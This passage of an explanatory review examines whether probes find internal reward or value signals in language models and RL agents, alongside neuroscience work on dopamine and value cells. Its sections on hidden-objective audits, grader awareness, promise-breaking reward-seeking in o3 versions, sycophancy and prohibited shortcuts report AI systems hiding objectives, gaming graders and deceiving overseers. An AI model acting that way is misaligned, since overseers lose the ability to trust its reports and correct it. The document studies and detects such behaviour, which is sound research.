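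- Positive film reviews: three models learned by PPO to continue the openings of reviews. The reward came from VADER, a list of words that people had rated from −4 to +4. It was the sum of the ratings divided by 5, limited to between −10 and 10.
- Helpful and harmless answers: four models learned by DPO from pairs of answers.
- Toxic answers: the same four models learned by DPO to prefer the more toxic answer.

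They then built the probes as follows:

1. They selected the five layers whose weights had changed most in fine-tuning and trained sparse autoencoders on each layer's activations.
2. They made triples of a positive, a neutral and a negative text, such as "That movie was great", "That movie was okay" and "That movie was awful".
3. They passed the activations for each text through the autoencoders, joined the outputs of the five layers, and measured how far the positive and negative texts lay from the neutral one.
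4. They put a minus sign before the distance to the negative text.
5. For the film reviews, they trained a linear probe to predict these signed distances. For the other two tasks, a logistic probe predicted only whether the text was positive or negative.

The logistic probes were right at least 99.8 per cent of the time in all eight combinations of model and task. The film-review probes did far worse. Marks and colleagues compared these probes' outputs with the VADER ratings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated. Tau was 0.093 for the best model and 0.042 and 0.023 for the others, and only the best result was statistically significant.

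The best model's probe nevertheless gave the right sign to 82 per cent of positive words and 91 per cent of negative ones. If the test had equal numbers of each, signs that accurate would normally produce a tau above 0.2. The two results are hard to reconcile unless most of the words had the same sign or the two tests used different words.

#### What the labels measure

A distance is never negative, so the sign of each label comes entirely from the dataset. Suppose the activations for "great" lie 3 units from those for "okay", and the activations for "awful" lie 4 units away. Then "great" is labeled 3 and "awful" is labeled −4. If the researchers had treated "awful" as the positive word, the labels would have been −3 and 4, even though the model was the same.

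They did something similar for the toxicity task, where they swapped the positive and negative texts because training rewarded toxicity. The probe still had to distinguish toxic texts from harmless ones, which could be done almost perfectly with any model that represents the difference, whether its training had rewarded toxicity, punished it or ignored it. The accuracy of 99.8 per cent may therefore show only that the two kinds of text are easy to tell apart. In a plot of the logistic probe's inputs, a single direction accounted for 97 per cent of the variation.

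The distance is also a doubtful measure of approval, since a word's activations may lie far from those of "okay" just because the word is rare. People rated "precious" at 2.7, for example, while one model's probe gave it −0.81. Marks and colleagues treat such gaps as signs that the model learned something different from the human ratings, but faulty labels could also explain them.

The controls that Marks and colleagues ran don't show whether training on feedback created the information their probes found. They compared the film-review probes with a probe that had random weights, which shows only that fitting the probe helped. They report no probe trained on an untuned base model. In a side experiment, GPT-4 described 50 features from a tuned model and 50 from its base version. The number of descriptions about film reviews and opinions rose from 13 for the base model to 21 for the tuned one,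 but Marks and colleagues accept that this can't show that the model internalized the reward.

The researchers also had GPT-4 pick out features related to the film-review task, then switched these features off. The average reward fell from 2.07 to 1.96 in one model and from 1.95 to 1.69 in another, and stayed at 1.43 in the third. So these features had some influence on how positively two of the models wrote. One would expect the same of features for positive language, even in a model with no estimate of its reward.

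More recent probes can have the same problem with labels. *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models* (2026) subtracts the activations for a rejected answer from those for the chosen one and trains probes at every layer to distinguish chosen from rejected answers. The labels are again the raters' choices, so a probe could succeed by detecting length or tone.

### Utility probes

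A probe's labels can also come from the model's own choices. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, asked 23 language models which of two outcomes they would prefer, using a set of 500 outcomes such as receiving a pet parrot. They asked each question with the options in both orders, then fitted a utility to each outcome. In their model, an outcome's utility varies randomly around a mean μ with variance σ², and the probability of choosing x over y is

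P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the means are 1 and 0 and both variances are 0.5, the model should choose x 84 per cent of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues next trained linear probes to predict the mean and variance of each outcome's utility from the model's activations for its description. In larger models, the predicted utilities explained the choices nearly as well as the directly fitted ones. They conclude that the models contain representations of utility.

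Some of their results concern value in the reinforcement-learning sense. They described 20 two-step situations, in which a starting state leads to a good or a bad outcome with known probabilities. Larger models' utilities more closely matched a value function calculated from rewards for the final outcomes. The match disappeared when the researchers made the probabilities unrealistic.

The objection about question length and correctness probes also applies to this probe result. Most people would rather have a parrot than a fine, and a probe might predict such rankings from the meaning of the descriptions alone. Mazeika and colleagues did not change activations to test whether the decoded utilities affected the choices.

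Another objection is that answering questions about preferences differs from acting on them. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven newer models and predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average, but reported a gap between these utilities and the models' behaviour. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) found that preferences inferred from choices with uncertain outcomes described later actions substantially better than stated preferences did. When Mazeika and colleagues asked open-ended questions, the largest models named their highest-utility option a little over 60 per cent of the time.

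#### Testing whether utilities affect choices

Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) addressed several of these objections in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They had two models choose which of two tasks to carry out, fitted utilities to 6,000 tasks, and trained a linear probe to predict the utilities, using most of the tasks. For Gemma-3-27B, the probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 on new tasks and 0.83 on topics left out of its training. A baseline probe trained on the outputs of a separate text-encoding model, which represents what a task is about, did worse.

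They then told the models to play an evil persona, which should change how attractive the same tasks are. The table shows the average score for carrying out a harmful task minus the score for a harmless one on the same topic.

| Probe | Default assistant | Evil persona |
|---|---|---|
| On Gemma's activations | −4.52 | +1.15 |
| On the text encoder's outputs | −3.23 | −1.01 |

Only the probe on Gemma's activations reversed the order. Adding the probe's direction to the activations for one task and subtracting it from those for the other raised the chance that Gemma chose the first task to about 99 per cent. Reversing the signs lowered it to about 1 per cent, and a random direction of the same size had no effect.

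The same methods produced no comparable effect on Qwen-3.5-122B, although its probe was more accurate than Gemma's, with a correlation of 0.94 on new tasks. So a probe's accuracy is a poor guide to whether its direction influences behaviour.

The direction in Gemma might represent what the persona prefers or what the user expects the persona to do. Gilg and colleagues argue against the second reading because steering can make Gemma choose tasks that conflict with its persona prompt. But strengthening a representation of what the user expects could have the same effect. The direction also separates true statements from false ones, which suggests that it represents something broader than a preference between tasks.

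### Sycophancy and the user's approval

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to flatter users or agree with them when they are wrong. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found separate directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise. Steering along the direction for sycophantic agreement changed that behaviour but barely affected genuine agreement, and neither agreement direction affected praise. This is evidence against explaining sycophancy by a single internal estimate of the user's approval, which would make agreement and praise rise and fall together.

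In *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026), a direction meant to capture sycophancy turned out to capture agreement in general. Steering against it reduced agreement with correct statements by 30 per cent when the prompt was neutral, but by only 3 per cent when it was casual. The model was sycophantic almost only with the casual prompt, so steering reduced correct agreement most where there was hardly any sycophancy to remove.

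*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) found no direction that controlled whether its models gave in to a user's objections. It also cites a study by Genadi and colleagues in which probes detected sycophancy in the residual stream, but steering along the probes' directions did not work. Steering worked only in a few attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens.

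### The hidden-objective audit

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Samuel Marks and colleagues gave a model a hidden objective to see whether others could discover it. According to *Diff Mining* (2026), they gave the model 52 false beliefs about what reward models prefer, such as recipes containing chocolate. They trained it to exploit such biases and then to hide that it did so. Four teams investigated the model without knowing its objective, and *AuditBench* (2026) reports that three of them found it.

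Other researchers have since built an open copy from Llama 3.3 70B. Asking this model about its objective doesn't reveal it. In a baseline test in *Split Personality Training* (2026), the model admitted to exploiting reward models 0 per cent of the time. *Diff Mining* instead looks for tokens that the fine-tuned model favours more than the original does. It found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 biases. The top tokens included "AI", which points to the biases' common theme.

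This comparison uses the model's output scores rather than its activations, and it shows what the fine-tuning was about. A model that had only read about the biases might favour many of the same tokens. To find out whether the model exploits the biases, a researcher has to ask for a recipe and see whether it contains chocolate. Even then, adding chocolate could be a habit that training had rewarded directly. The evidence would be stronger if the model exploited a bias it had read about but had never been rewarded for exploiting, because a directly rewarded habit can't explain that.

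### Representations of graders in Claude Mythos 5

Developers have begun to look for representations of graders in models they didn't deliberately corrupt. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 describes one such investigation of another version of the model. The investigation covered training environments for coding, which Anthropic had sorted by the risk that a model could raise its reward by exploiting a language-model grader.

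The main tool was a natural language autoencoder, in which one network describes an activation in words and another reconstructs the activation from the description. For each coding episode, the researchers obtained descriptions for 50 random tokens, and a language model judged whether they showed awareness of a grader. The judge labeled it nominal if the descriptions only noted that a grader existed, and exploitative if they concerned how the grader would interpret the model's actions.

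Both kinds were much more common in the high-risk environments, and both increased during training. The model almost never mentioned the grader in its written text. In an example from elsewhere in the system card, the model found the finished solution in a project's history and matched its own code to it. In its visible reasoning, it presented this as ordinary engineering, but the descriptions of its activations included references to making the work look like good practice.

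Anthropic warns that these descriptions can contain invented details. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment by Chalnev in which such descriptions picked out the right activation from 1,000 candidates 95.7 per cent of the time, but linear probes classified the same activations better. A description can therefore identify an activation without accurately explaining what it represents.

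As a check, Anthropic compared the activations after "The Assistant is writing code:" with those after versions that mentioned training, grading or exploiting a judge, and used the differences as directions for grader awareness. Activations matched these directions more closely in high-risk environments and, within those environments, in episodes that the autoencoder had flagged. This agreement makes it more likely that the activations carry information about being graded, but it does little to confirm the autoencoder's detailed wording. Anthropic also tried sparse autoencoders, which failed to measure grader awareness.

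#### Steering against grader awareness

The researchers then shifted the model's activations away from three of these directions while it worked in high-risk environments. The model became less likely to flag minor decisions as judgement calls, advertise its own good conduct, or declare that it was following instructions, all of which the researchers believed graders encouraged. The part of the reward that depended on such behaviour also fell, most of all for the most specific direction, but the model's solutions changed little.

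Anthropic kept the steering weak enough not to noticeably harm the text, but the steering's effects have two possible explanations. The model may predict what the grader likes and write accordingly. Or training may have taught it to hedge and declare in settings that resemble a graded exercise, and the steering removed the cue for that habit. We can't tell which explanation is right from the three directions or the fall in reward.

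A further experiment suggests that other cues also matter. When Anthropic rewrote training prompts to resemble real use, the three habits and the reward declined, but measured grader awareness fell only modestly. Grader awareness was low in transcripts of the model's actual use inside the company.

#### Related directions

*From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) extracted a direction for awareness of an automated evaluator from 60 pairs of sentences and classified all 20 held-out pairs correctly. A direction that is right only 86 per cent of the time would still get all 20 right about once in 20 attempts. The sentences came from outside coding, so the test shows that the model distinguishes statements about being checked, but not that this distinction matters when the model cheats on code.

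Representations can also serve as a training signal. *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026) trained models on a number puzzle in which the task reward favoured a prohibited shortcut called peeking. The researchers reduced the reward whenever the activations resembled those that accompany prohibited actions, and the rate of peeking fell to at most 0.004. They derived the signal by comparing prohibited tool calls with permitted ones, so it tracked the prohibited action rather than the expected score.

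### Changing what a model believes about its grader

A researcher can distinguish score-seeking from habit by reversing what the model believes the grader wants. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, using intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 that had received no safety training. They fine-tuned two copies of each version, each on a different set of invented documents. In one set, the grader rewards completing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty, and in the other these preferences are swapped. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

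| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards completion | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A fixed habit of finishing tasks can't explain the late result, because the copies differ only in what the documents taught them. Obedience to the developer can't explain it either, because in the right-hand column the leadership wants the task completed, yet the model usually keeps its promise. Both sets of documents discuss honesty, which may have made the models more honest overall, but this would affect both copies.

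The late version therefore seeks the grader's approval, at least in this task. Højmark and colleagues found similar upward trends for harmless choices of coding style. They also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and a version of it trained to cheat on tests. The average shift towards the grader's preference was 33 percentage points in the ordinary model and 86 in the version trained to cheat. The method doesn't show whether a model seeks approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification.

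Højmark and colleagues measured behaviour rather than activations, but their paired copies would suit the probe experiment with the chocolate recipes. A researcher could show both copies the same finished answer, keeping quality constant while the score each copy should expect differs. A probe for the predicted score should then give different outputs for the two copies, while a quality probe should give nearly the same output for both. Next, the researcher could shift the score signal in one copy towards its level in the other. If that copy began to keep or break its promises accordingly, the probe would have found a prediction that the model uses to seek approval.

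## What the search for value signals in the brain teaches

Neuroscientists looked for value estimates in brains long before anyone probed a language model for them. They recorded from neurons, compared the recordings with values inferred from behaviour, and stimulated or silenced the cells that seemed to encode value. Some of their conclusions are now disputed, often because of an inference that researchers could just as easily make about an artificial neural network.

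### Dopamine as a reward prediction error

Dopamine is a chemical that certain neurons deep in the brain release into regions involved in motivation and learning. Schultz, Dayan and Montague (1997), in *A Neural Substrate of Prediction and Reward*, argued that these neurons signal a TD error. Their evidence came from electrode recordings of single neurons in monkeys. In one task, a monkey learned to earn a reward, such as a drop of juice, by touching a lever when a small light came on. Before training, most of the neurons fired a short burst just after the reward. After several days, they fired when the light came on and no longer responded to the reward. If the reward didn't arrive, their firing fell below its usual rate at the moment the reward was due.

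A TD error behaves in the same way. Suppose the juice is worth 1 and there is no discounting. Before training, the monkey predicts nothing, so the juice produces an error of 1. After training, the light raises the predicted value from 0 to 1, so the error of 1 occurs at the light instead. When the juice arrives, the reward of 1 cancels the fall in predicted value from 1 to 0, and the error is 0. If the juice doesn't arrive, the predicted value still falls, and the error is −1.

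If someone assumed that the strongest response showed what the monkey was after, they would conclude that it was after the juice before training and the light afterwards, although juice was the reward throughout. A jump in a critic's value trace can be misread in the same way, because it marks when new information arrived. A researcher can check for this mistake by giving the reward without warning, or by showing the cue and withholding the reward, and watching where the signal moves.

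The theory also explains an effect called blocking. If a rat has learned that a light predicts food, and a sound then accompanies the light, the rat learns nothing about the sound because the light leaves no prediction error to learn from. The CoinRun critic that did not respond to the coin may have learned in a similar way. Once the critic had begun to predict reward from the end wall, the coin beside the wall could do little to reduce the remaining error.

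### Rival accounts of dopamine

A recent experiment in mice suggests how a brain could compute a TD error. Naoshige Uchida's team at Harvard paired an odour with direct stimulation of dopamine fibres instead of with water (Mesa, 2026, *Reward-learning algorithm hardwired into dopamine circuit*). Neurons in the striatum, a region that receives dopamine, came to respond to the odour. When the team stimulated these neurons, the dopamine neurons fired a burst and were inhibited after a delay. The delayed inhibition subtracts the recent signal from the current one, which approximates the change in predicted value. Dopamine neurons in untrained mice responded the same way, so the circuit seems to exist before any learning.

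In the main competing account, adjusted net contingency for causal relations (ANCCR), dopamine neurons signal whether a meaningful event is causally related to a recent one. A TD learner works forwards from the light to the reward that will follow, whereas ANCCR works backwards from the reward to the events that usually precede it. If a light comes before every drop of juice but half of all lights bring no juice, the forward link has a strength of 0.5 and the backward link a strength of 1. Vijay Namboodiri, who proposed ANCCR, told Mesa that the mouse results don't totally rule it out. His model also subtracts the value of the previous state from that of the current one, so a circuit that does this subtraction is compatible with both accounts.

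Other neuroscientists propose that some dopamine neurons signal an action prediction error, the difference between what an animal does and what it usually does in that situation. This signal includes no estimate of value. It would strengthen whatever the animal does repeatedly, and could build a habit that continues after the reward stops.

*The curious case of dopaminergic prediction errors and learning associative information beyond value*, a 2025 review in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience*, questions the assumption that dopamine has no role in learning about features of a reward that don't affect its value. Suppose a rat expects a banana-flavoured drink and gets a chocolate-flavoured one that it likes equally well. A pure value error would be zero, but the rat can still learn about the change in flavour. The review concludes from studies in rats and humans that dopamine signals carry information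 about such features as well as about value.

Defenders of the prediction-error account have conceded part of this. In *Explaining dopamine through prediction errors and beyond*, Gershman, Assad and colleagues (2024) call its original form "probably too simple". They think a broader notion of prediction error can answer the main objections, such as the finding that dopamine also responds to sensory and motor events. They may be right, but under a broader notion, finding a prediction error in the brain reveals less about reward.

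The dispute has lasted partly because the accounts predict similar results in ordinary experiments, where nearly every surprise concerns reward. A language model feature that follows TD errors in a points game is ambiguous in the same way. The Llama features described earlier also followed TD errors in a random walk that had no rewards. A researcher could test the feature with a version of the flavour swap, replacing the expected apple in the two-step game with a different fruit that leads to the same points. If the feature responds, it tracks more than value.

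### Wanting and liking

Rats will press a bar to stimulate pathways associated with dopamine, and Schultz and colleagues note that they often choose this over food and sex. The psychologist Kent Berridge and his colleagues distinguish wanting, the pull towards a reward, from liking, the pleasure of receiving it, so the rats may want the stimulation without enjoying it. Rats that have lost nearly all their dopamine stop seeking food, but if an experimenter puts sugar water in their mouths, they still make the tongue movements that rats normally make in response to a sweet taste. On Berridge's account, dopamine gives a stimulus "incentive salience", which makes it attractive without making it more pleasant. This would explain how a drug user can come to crave a drug more without enjoying it more.

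Schultz (2015), in *Neuronal Reward and Decision Signals*, accepts that desire and pleasure differ but rejects incentive salience as an account of dopamine. He considers it at odds with the evidence that dopamine drives learning, and traces it to a time when researchers had not yet separated the neurons' brief first response, which reflects attention, from the later part. He also doubts that anyone can measure pleasure objectively in an animal. That last objection is fair, but the rats' loss of interest in food still needs an explanation, because an effect on learning alone would not obviously stop an animal from eating familiar food.

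Researchers can make the corresponding mistake, using one measure as a stand-in for another, without attributing pleasure to a network. In CoinRun, the reward was for the coin, the critic's output peaked at the wall, and the actor ran past it. To separate the critic's estimate from the actor's behavior, a researcher can read the critic when the agent is right beside an object, then start the agent some distance away and see whether it goes to the object.

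### Value cells in the orbitofrontal cortex

Prediction errors signal change. To find signals of value itself, many neuroscientists have looked to the orbitofrontal cortex, a brain area just above the eyes. Padoa-Schioppa and Assad (2006), in *Neurons in Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value*, recorded neurons there while monkeys chose between two juices in varying amounts. The choices showed how much each monkey valued one juice relative to the other. For example, a monkey that was indifferent between one drop of juice A and three drops of juice B valued a drop of A three times as much as a drop of B.

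Of 931 cells, 505 (54 per cent) changed their firing with the offers. Some tracked the value of one juice on offer, some tracked the value of the juice the monkey chose, and others tracked which juice it chose. Fewer than 5 per cent responded to the position of the offers or the direction of the monkey's movement. The cells therefore seemed to encode the goods rather than actions such as looking or reaching left.

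Cells that follow the chosen value are the best evidence of the three. Within one session, the value of juice B rises with the number of drops, so a cell that tracks the number of drops of B is hard to tell apart from one that encodes B's value. A chosen-value cell should respond equally to one drop of A and three drops of B, which have only their value in common. Letting the animal drink its fill can also separate value from appearance. According to *Theory Change in Cognitive Neurobiology*, orbitofrontal cells that respond to the odour of a juice respond less afterwards, although the odour is the same. A researcher could run a similar test on a language model by changing how many points an object earns in a game while keeping its description the same.

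None of this shows that the cells influence choices, so Padoa-Schioppa's laboratory tested whether they do by stimulating the area with electrodes while monkeys chose. A low current increased the subjective value of individual offers and shifted choices in a predictable direction. A high current disrupted both the calculation and the comparison of values and made choices more erratic. A follow-up, *Orbitofrontal cortex contributes to the comparison of values underlying economic choices* (Ballesta, Shi and Padoa-Schioppa, 2022), found further evidence that the area helps to compare the offers.

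The low-current result is much stronger evidence than the high-current one. Almost any damage to a decision process makes choices erratic, but a shift towards one particular offer is hard to explain unless the stimulated cells carry information about that offer. Of the language-model experiments described earlier, zeroing the "value neurons" resembles the high-current experiment, and steering Gemma's choice between tasks resembles the low-current one.

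Silencing the orbitofrontal cortex has produced conflicting results. In rats, *Medial orbitofrontal inactivation does not affect economic choice* found that inactivating the medial part didn't affect choices, and earlier work on the lateral part had found no effect either. In mice, *Neural mechanisms of economic choices in mice* reported that inactivating the lateral part disrupted choices. The species or the tasks may explain the difference. *Orbitofrontal cortex control of striatum leads economic decision-making* notes that several other regions also represent subjective value, and that interfering with each of them affects decisions. An animal that loses one of these signals might therefore use another and choose as before. Networks can have backups too, as the incomplete buzzsaw edit in CoinRun suggested, so if ablating a signal doesn't change a network's behavior, that is only weak evidence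 that the network doesn't use it.

Zhou, Gardner and Schoenbaum (2021), in *Is the core function of orbitofrontal cortex to signal values*, draw a different conclusion. They stress that animals can make simple choices without the orbitofrontal cortex when they have experienced the values directly. In the view they describe, the area represents the structure of the task, such as which events follow which, and value is only one of the things this structure helps to predict. A probe result showing value in MuZero's hidden states would be ambiguous in the same way, because those states also contain whatever the model needs to predict what happens next.

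### Choice without stored values

*The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex* (Hayden and Niv, 2021) questions whether the brain represents economic value at all. One reason is that economists infer values from choices, and they can do this for any sufficiently consistent set of choices, whatever process produced it. An animal that always takes the larger fruit, and the redder of two equally large ones, behaves as if it were maximizing a value, even though it only applies two rules. Similarly, researchers calculate a DPO model's implicit reward from its policy, and any policy is optimal for the implicit reward calculated from it.

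Hayden and Niv suggest that animals may learn directly which actions to take. *Striatal action-value neurons reconsidered* (Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein, 2018) simulates a learner that does this. It stores a single number, W, and chooses action 1 with probability p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵂ). If it takes action 1 and gets a reward, W rises by 0.17 × (1 − p), and if it gets none, W falls by the same amount. The learner can find which of two actions is rewarded more often without estimating the value of either.

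The usual test for action-value neurons can also pick out neurons that don't encode action values. Experimenters usually fit a Q-learning model to an animal's choices, calculate the two action values on each trial, and look for neurons whose firing correlates with exactly one of them. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein simulated neurons that encoded only the learner's probability of choosing action 1, and 38 per cent of them passed this test, compared with 9.5 per cent expected by chance. The choice probability depends on the difference between the fitted values, so it correlates with both. But because firing is noisy, often only one of the correlations reaches significance, and the test then classifies the neuron as encoding that action's value.

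Exposing the error requires situations where the preference is the same but the values differ. In the simulated task, the levers gave rewards with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.5 in one block and 0.5 and 0.1 in another. The gap is 0.4 in both, so a neuron that encodes the preference should end up firing about equally in the two blocks, while a neuron that encodes the value of the first lever should not. The same comparison would help with a PPO actor or a language model. If a probe reads action values, its outputs should differ between two states where the actor has the same preferences but the expected returns differ.

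### Activity that drifts

Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein's other demonstration is more unsettling because it involves neurons that have nothing to do with the task. They simulated 20,000 neurons whose firing rates drifted at random, and paired them with action values from unrelated simulated sessions. The standard test classified 42 per cent of these neurons as action-value neurons, the same percentage as for simulated neurons that did encode an action value.

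The test assumes that trials are independent, but action values change slowly as an animal learns, and the firing rates changed slowly too. Two slow curves often rise or fall together by chance over a few hundred trials. Recording more trials makes the problem worse, because a smaller correlation then counts as significant.

Recordings from real neurons can produce the same false positives. Elber-Dorozko and Loewenstein took recordings from a monkey's motor cortex and from the auditory cortex of anaesthetized rats, and matched them with simulated action values from a task the animals had never performed. The test classified 36 per cent of the motor cortex neurons and 23 per cent of the auditory cortex neurons as encoding those values.

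They proposed a control that uses mismatched sessions. A neuron that encodes an action value should follow the values from its own session more closely than values from other days. In recordings from the basal ganglia, a group of regions that includes the striatum, the standard method found action values in 32 per cent of cases. With the control, the share fell to 3.6 per cent, when chance alone would produce about 2. Another remedy is to mix the reward probabilities at random from trial to trial, and to require that a neuron follow both the sum and the difference of the two probabilities. In simulations, this dealt with both errors:

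| What the simulated neurons encode | Pass the standard test | Pass the test with mixed trials |
|---|---|---|
| The value of one action | 42% | 32% |
| The probability of choosing an action | 38% | 5% |
| Nothing (random drift) | 42% | 0.2% |

In *Robust and distributed neural representation of action values*, Shin, Jang and colleagues (2021) replied by reanalysing their earlier recordings from rats and monkeys. They argued that mismatched sessions can be too strict a control. In their rat experiments, the better side switched about every 40 trials, so action values from different days rose and fell almost together or moved in almost exactly opposite directions. A genuine action-value neuron would then also match action values from the wrong day. They added three tests based on simulated behaviour or scrambled neural data, and checked that none produced too many false positives. With all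 three, they found more action-value neurons than expected by chance in every rat brain region examined except one part of the striatum. With mismatched sessions they found fewer, but still more than expected by chance in several regions.

These regions therefore probably do contain information about action values. The reply gives weaker support for neurons dedicated to action value. Depending on the region, 26 to 63 per cent of the neurons that tracked an action value also tracked the sum of the two values, and 13 to 43 per cent also tracked their difference. Shin and colleagues conclude that the same populations carry several decision variables at once.

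Drift is easy to overlook in a trained agent. In a maze where value climbs steadily towards the exit, any activation that counts steps will predict value. The random labels described earlier for control tasks wouldn't reveal this, because they vary randomly from room to room and a step counter can't predict them. The probe would therefore beat its control even if it read only the time. A better control pairs the activations from one episode with the values from another. If the probe does nearly as well on these pairs, it may be reading only the time. But if all the episodes follow a similar course, Shin and colleagues' objection applies, and the researcher needs episodes in which value falls as well as rises. It also helps to count episodes rather than steps, because ten thousand steps from 20 episodes may contain little more independent evidence than 20 observations.

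### Choosing the worst option

In most choice experiments, people pick what they like best, so the most rewarding option is also the one that fits their current goal. Frömer, Dean Wolf and Shenhav (2019) separated reward from goal fit by sometimes asking people to pick the worst option (*Goal congruency dominates reward value in accounting for behavioral and neural correlates*).

Thirty people rated consumer products from 0 to 10, then chose among sets of four while a scanner measured activity across the brain. Suppose the ratings in a set are 9, 5, 4 and 2. When the goal is to pick the best product, the right choice is rated 5.3 points above the average of the others. When the goal is to pick the worst, the right choice is rated 4 points below the average of the others, so it fits the goal better by 4 points. A brain region that compares the products by reward should show opposite signals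 in the two cases, while a region that compares them by fit with the goal should show similar signals.

The researchers examined a network of brain regions that earlier studies had linked to reward value. Its activity tracked how much better the chosen product fitted the goal (an estimated effect of 0.22) but showed no detectable relation to how much more rewarding the product was (−0.03). Response times also depended on the goal. People chose faster from attractive sets when picking the best product and more slowly when picking the worst. Another group, who received one of the products they had chosen among, behaved the same way.

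Activity in the same network also tracked the average reward value of the whole set (0.21), whichever instruction people had. This signal correlated with how much people said they liked the set, and Frömer and colleagues suggest that it reflects an automatic appraisal made alongside the choice. They also note that fit with the goal correlates with confidence, so the first signal might reflect how easy the choice felt. A scanner averages over many neurons, so individual cells could still compare options by reward.

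If a model is always told to answer well, a probe trained on it can't separate an answer's quality from its fit with the instructions. Telling the model to give wrong answers, as in the test proposed earlier, separates the two. Frömer and colleagues' result suggests that both signals may be present in the same activations, so the researcher should fit the probe to data from both instructions, with separate labels for quality and fit.

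### Differences between brains and networks

Researchers who study networks can record every activation, which neuroscientists can't do in a brain. A rhesus monkey's brain has more than two billion neurons, according to Schultz, while Padoa-Schioppa and Assad recorded from 931. But a search through millions of features will turn up some that match a value trace by accident, so the researcher should choose the feature on one set of episodes and test it on another.

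An animal also changes between trials, because it learns, tires and loses its thirst. A network with fixed weights can process the same input again and give practically the same activations, which makes comparisons between edited scenes much cleaner. Interventions are more exact as well. A current spreads to whatever cells lie near the electrode, but a researcher can shift a network's activations along one direction by a chosen amount. (The result may still be a pattern that never occurs in normal operation.)

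Some questions that divide neuroscientists can be answered for an artificial network without an experiment. *The learning primacy hypothesis of dopamine* (2025) reconsiders the common view that dopamine in the striatum both drives learning and affects how an animal acts at the moment. In a PPO agent, the code shows that the critic's output is used only for learning. Reading the code is less informative for a language model without a critic, because any value estimate would be mixed in with everything else the network computes.

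The developers, at least, also have a record of the training reward. But neuroscientists have to infer how much a monkey values a drop of juice. How the brain assigns that value is still unclear, as Nathaniel Daw of Princeton told Mesa.

In one respect, though, a signal that predicts reward is more informative in an animal than in a trained agent. Schultz defines a reward as anything that makes an individual come back for more, so a neuron that predicts reward in this sense predicts something the animal is disposed to work for. The machine learning definition of reward doesn't require the agent to have any such disposition, which is why the CoinRun agent could run past the coin.
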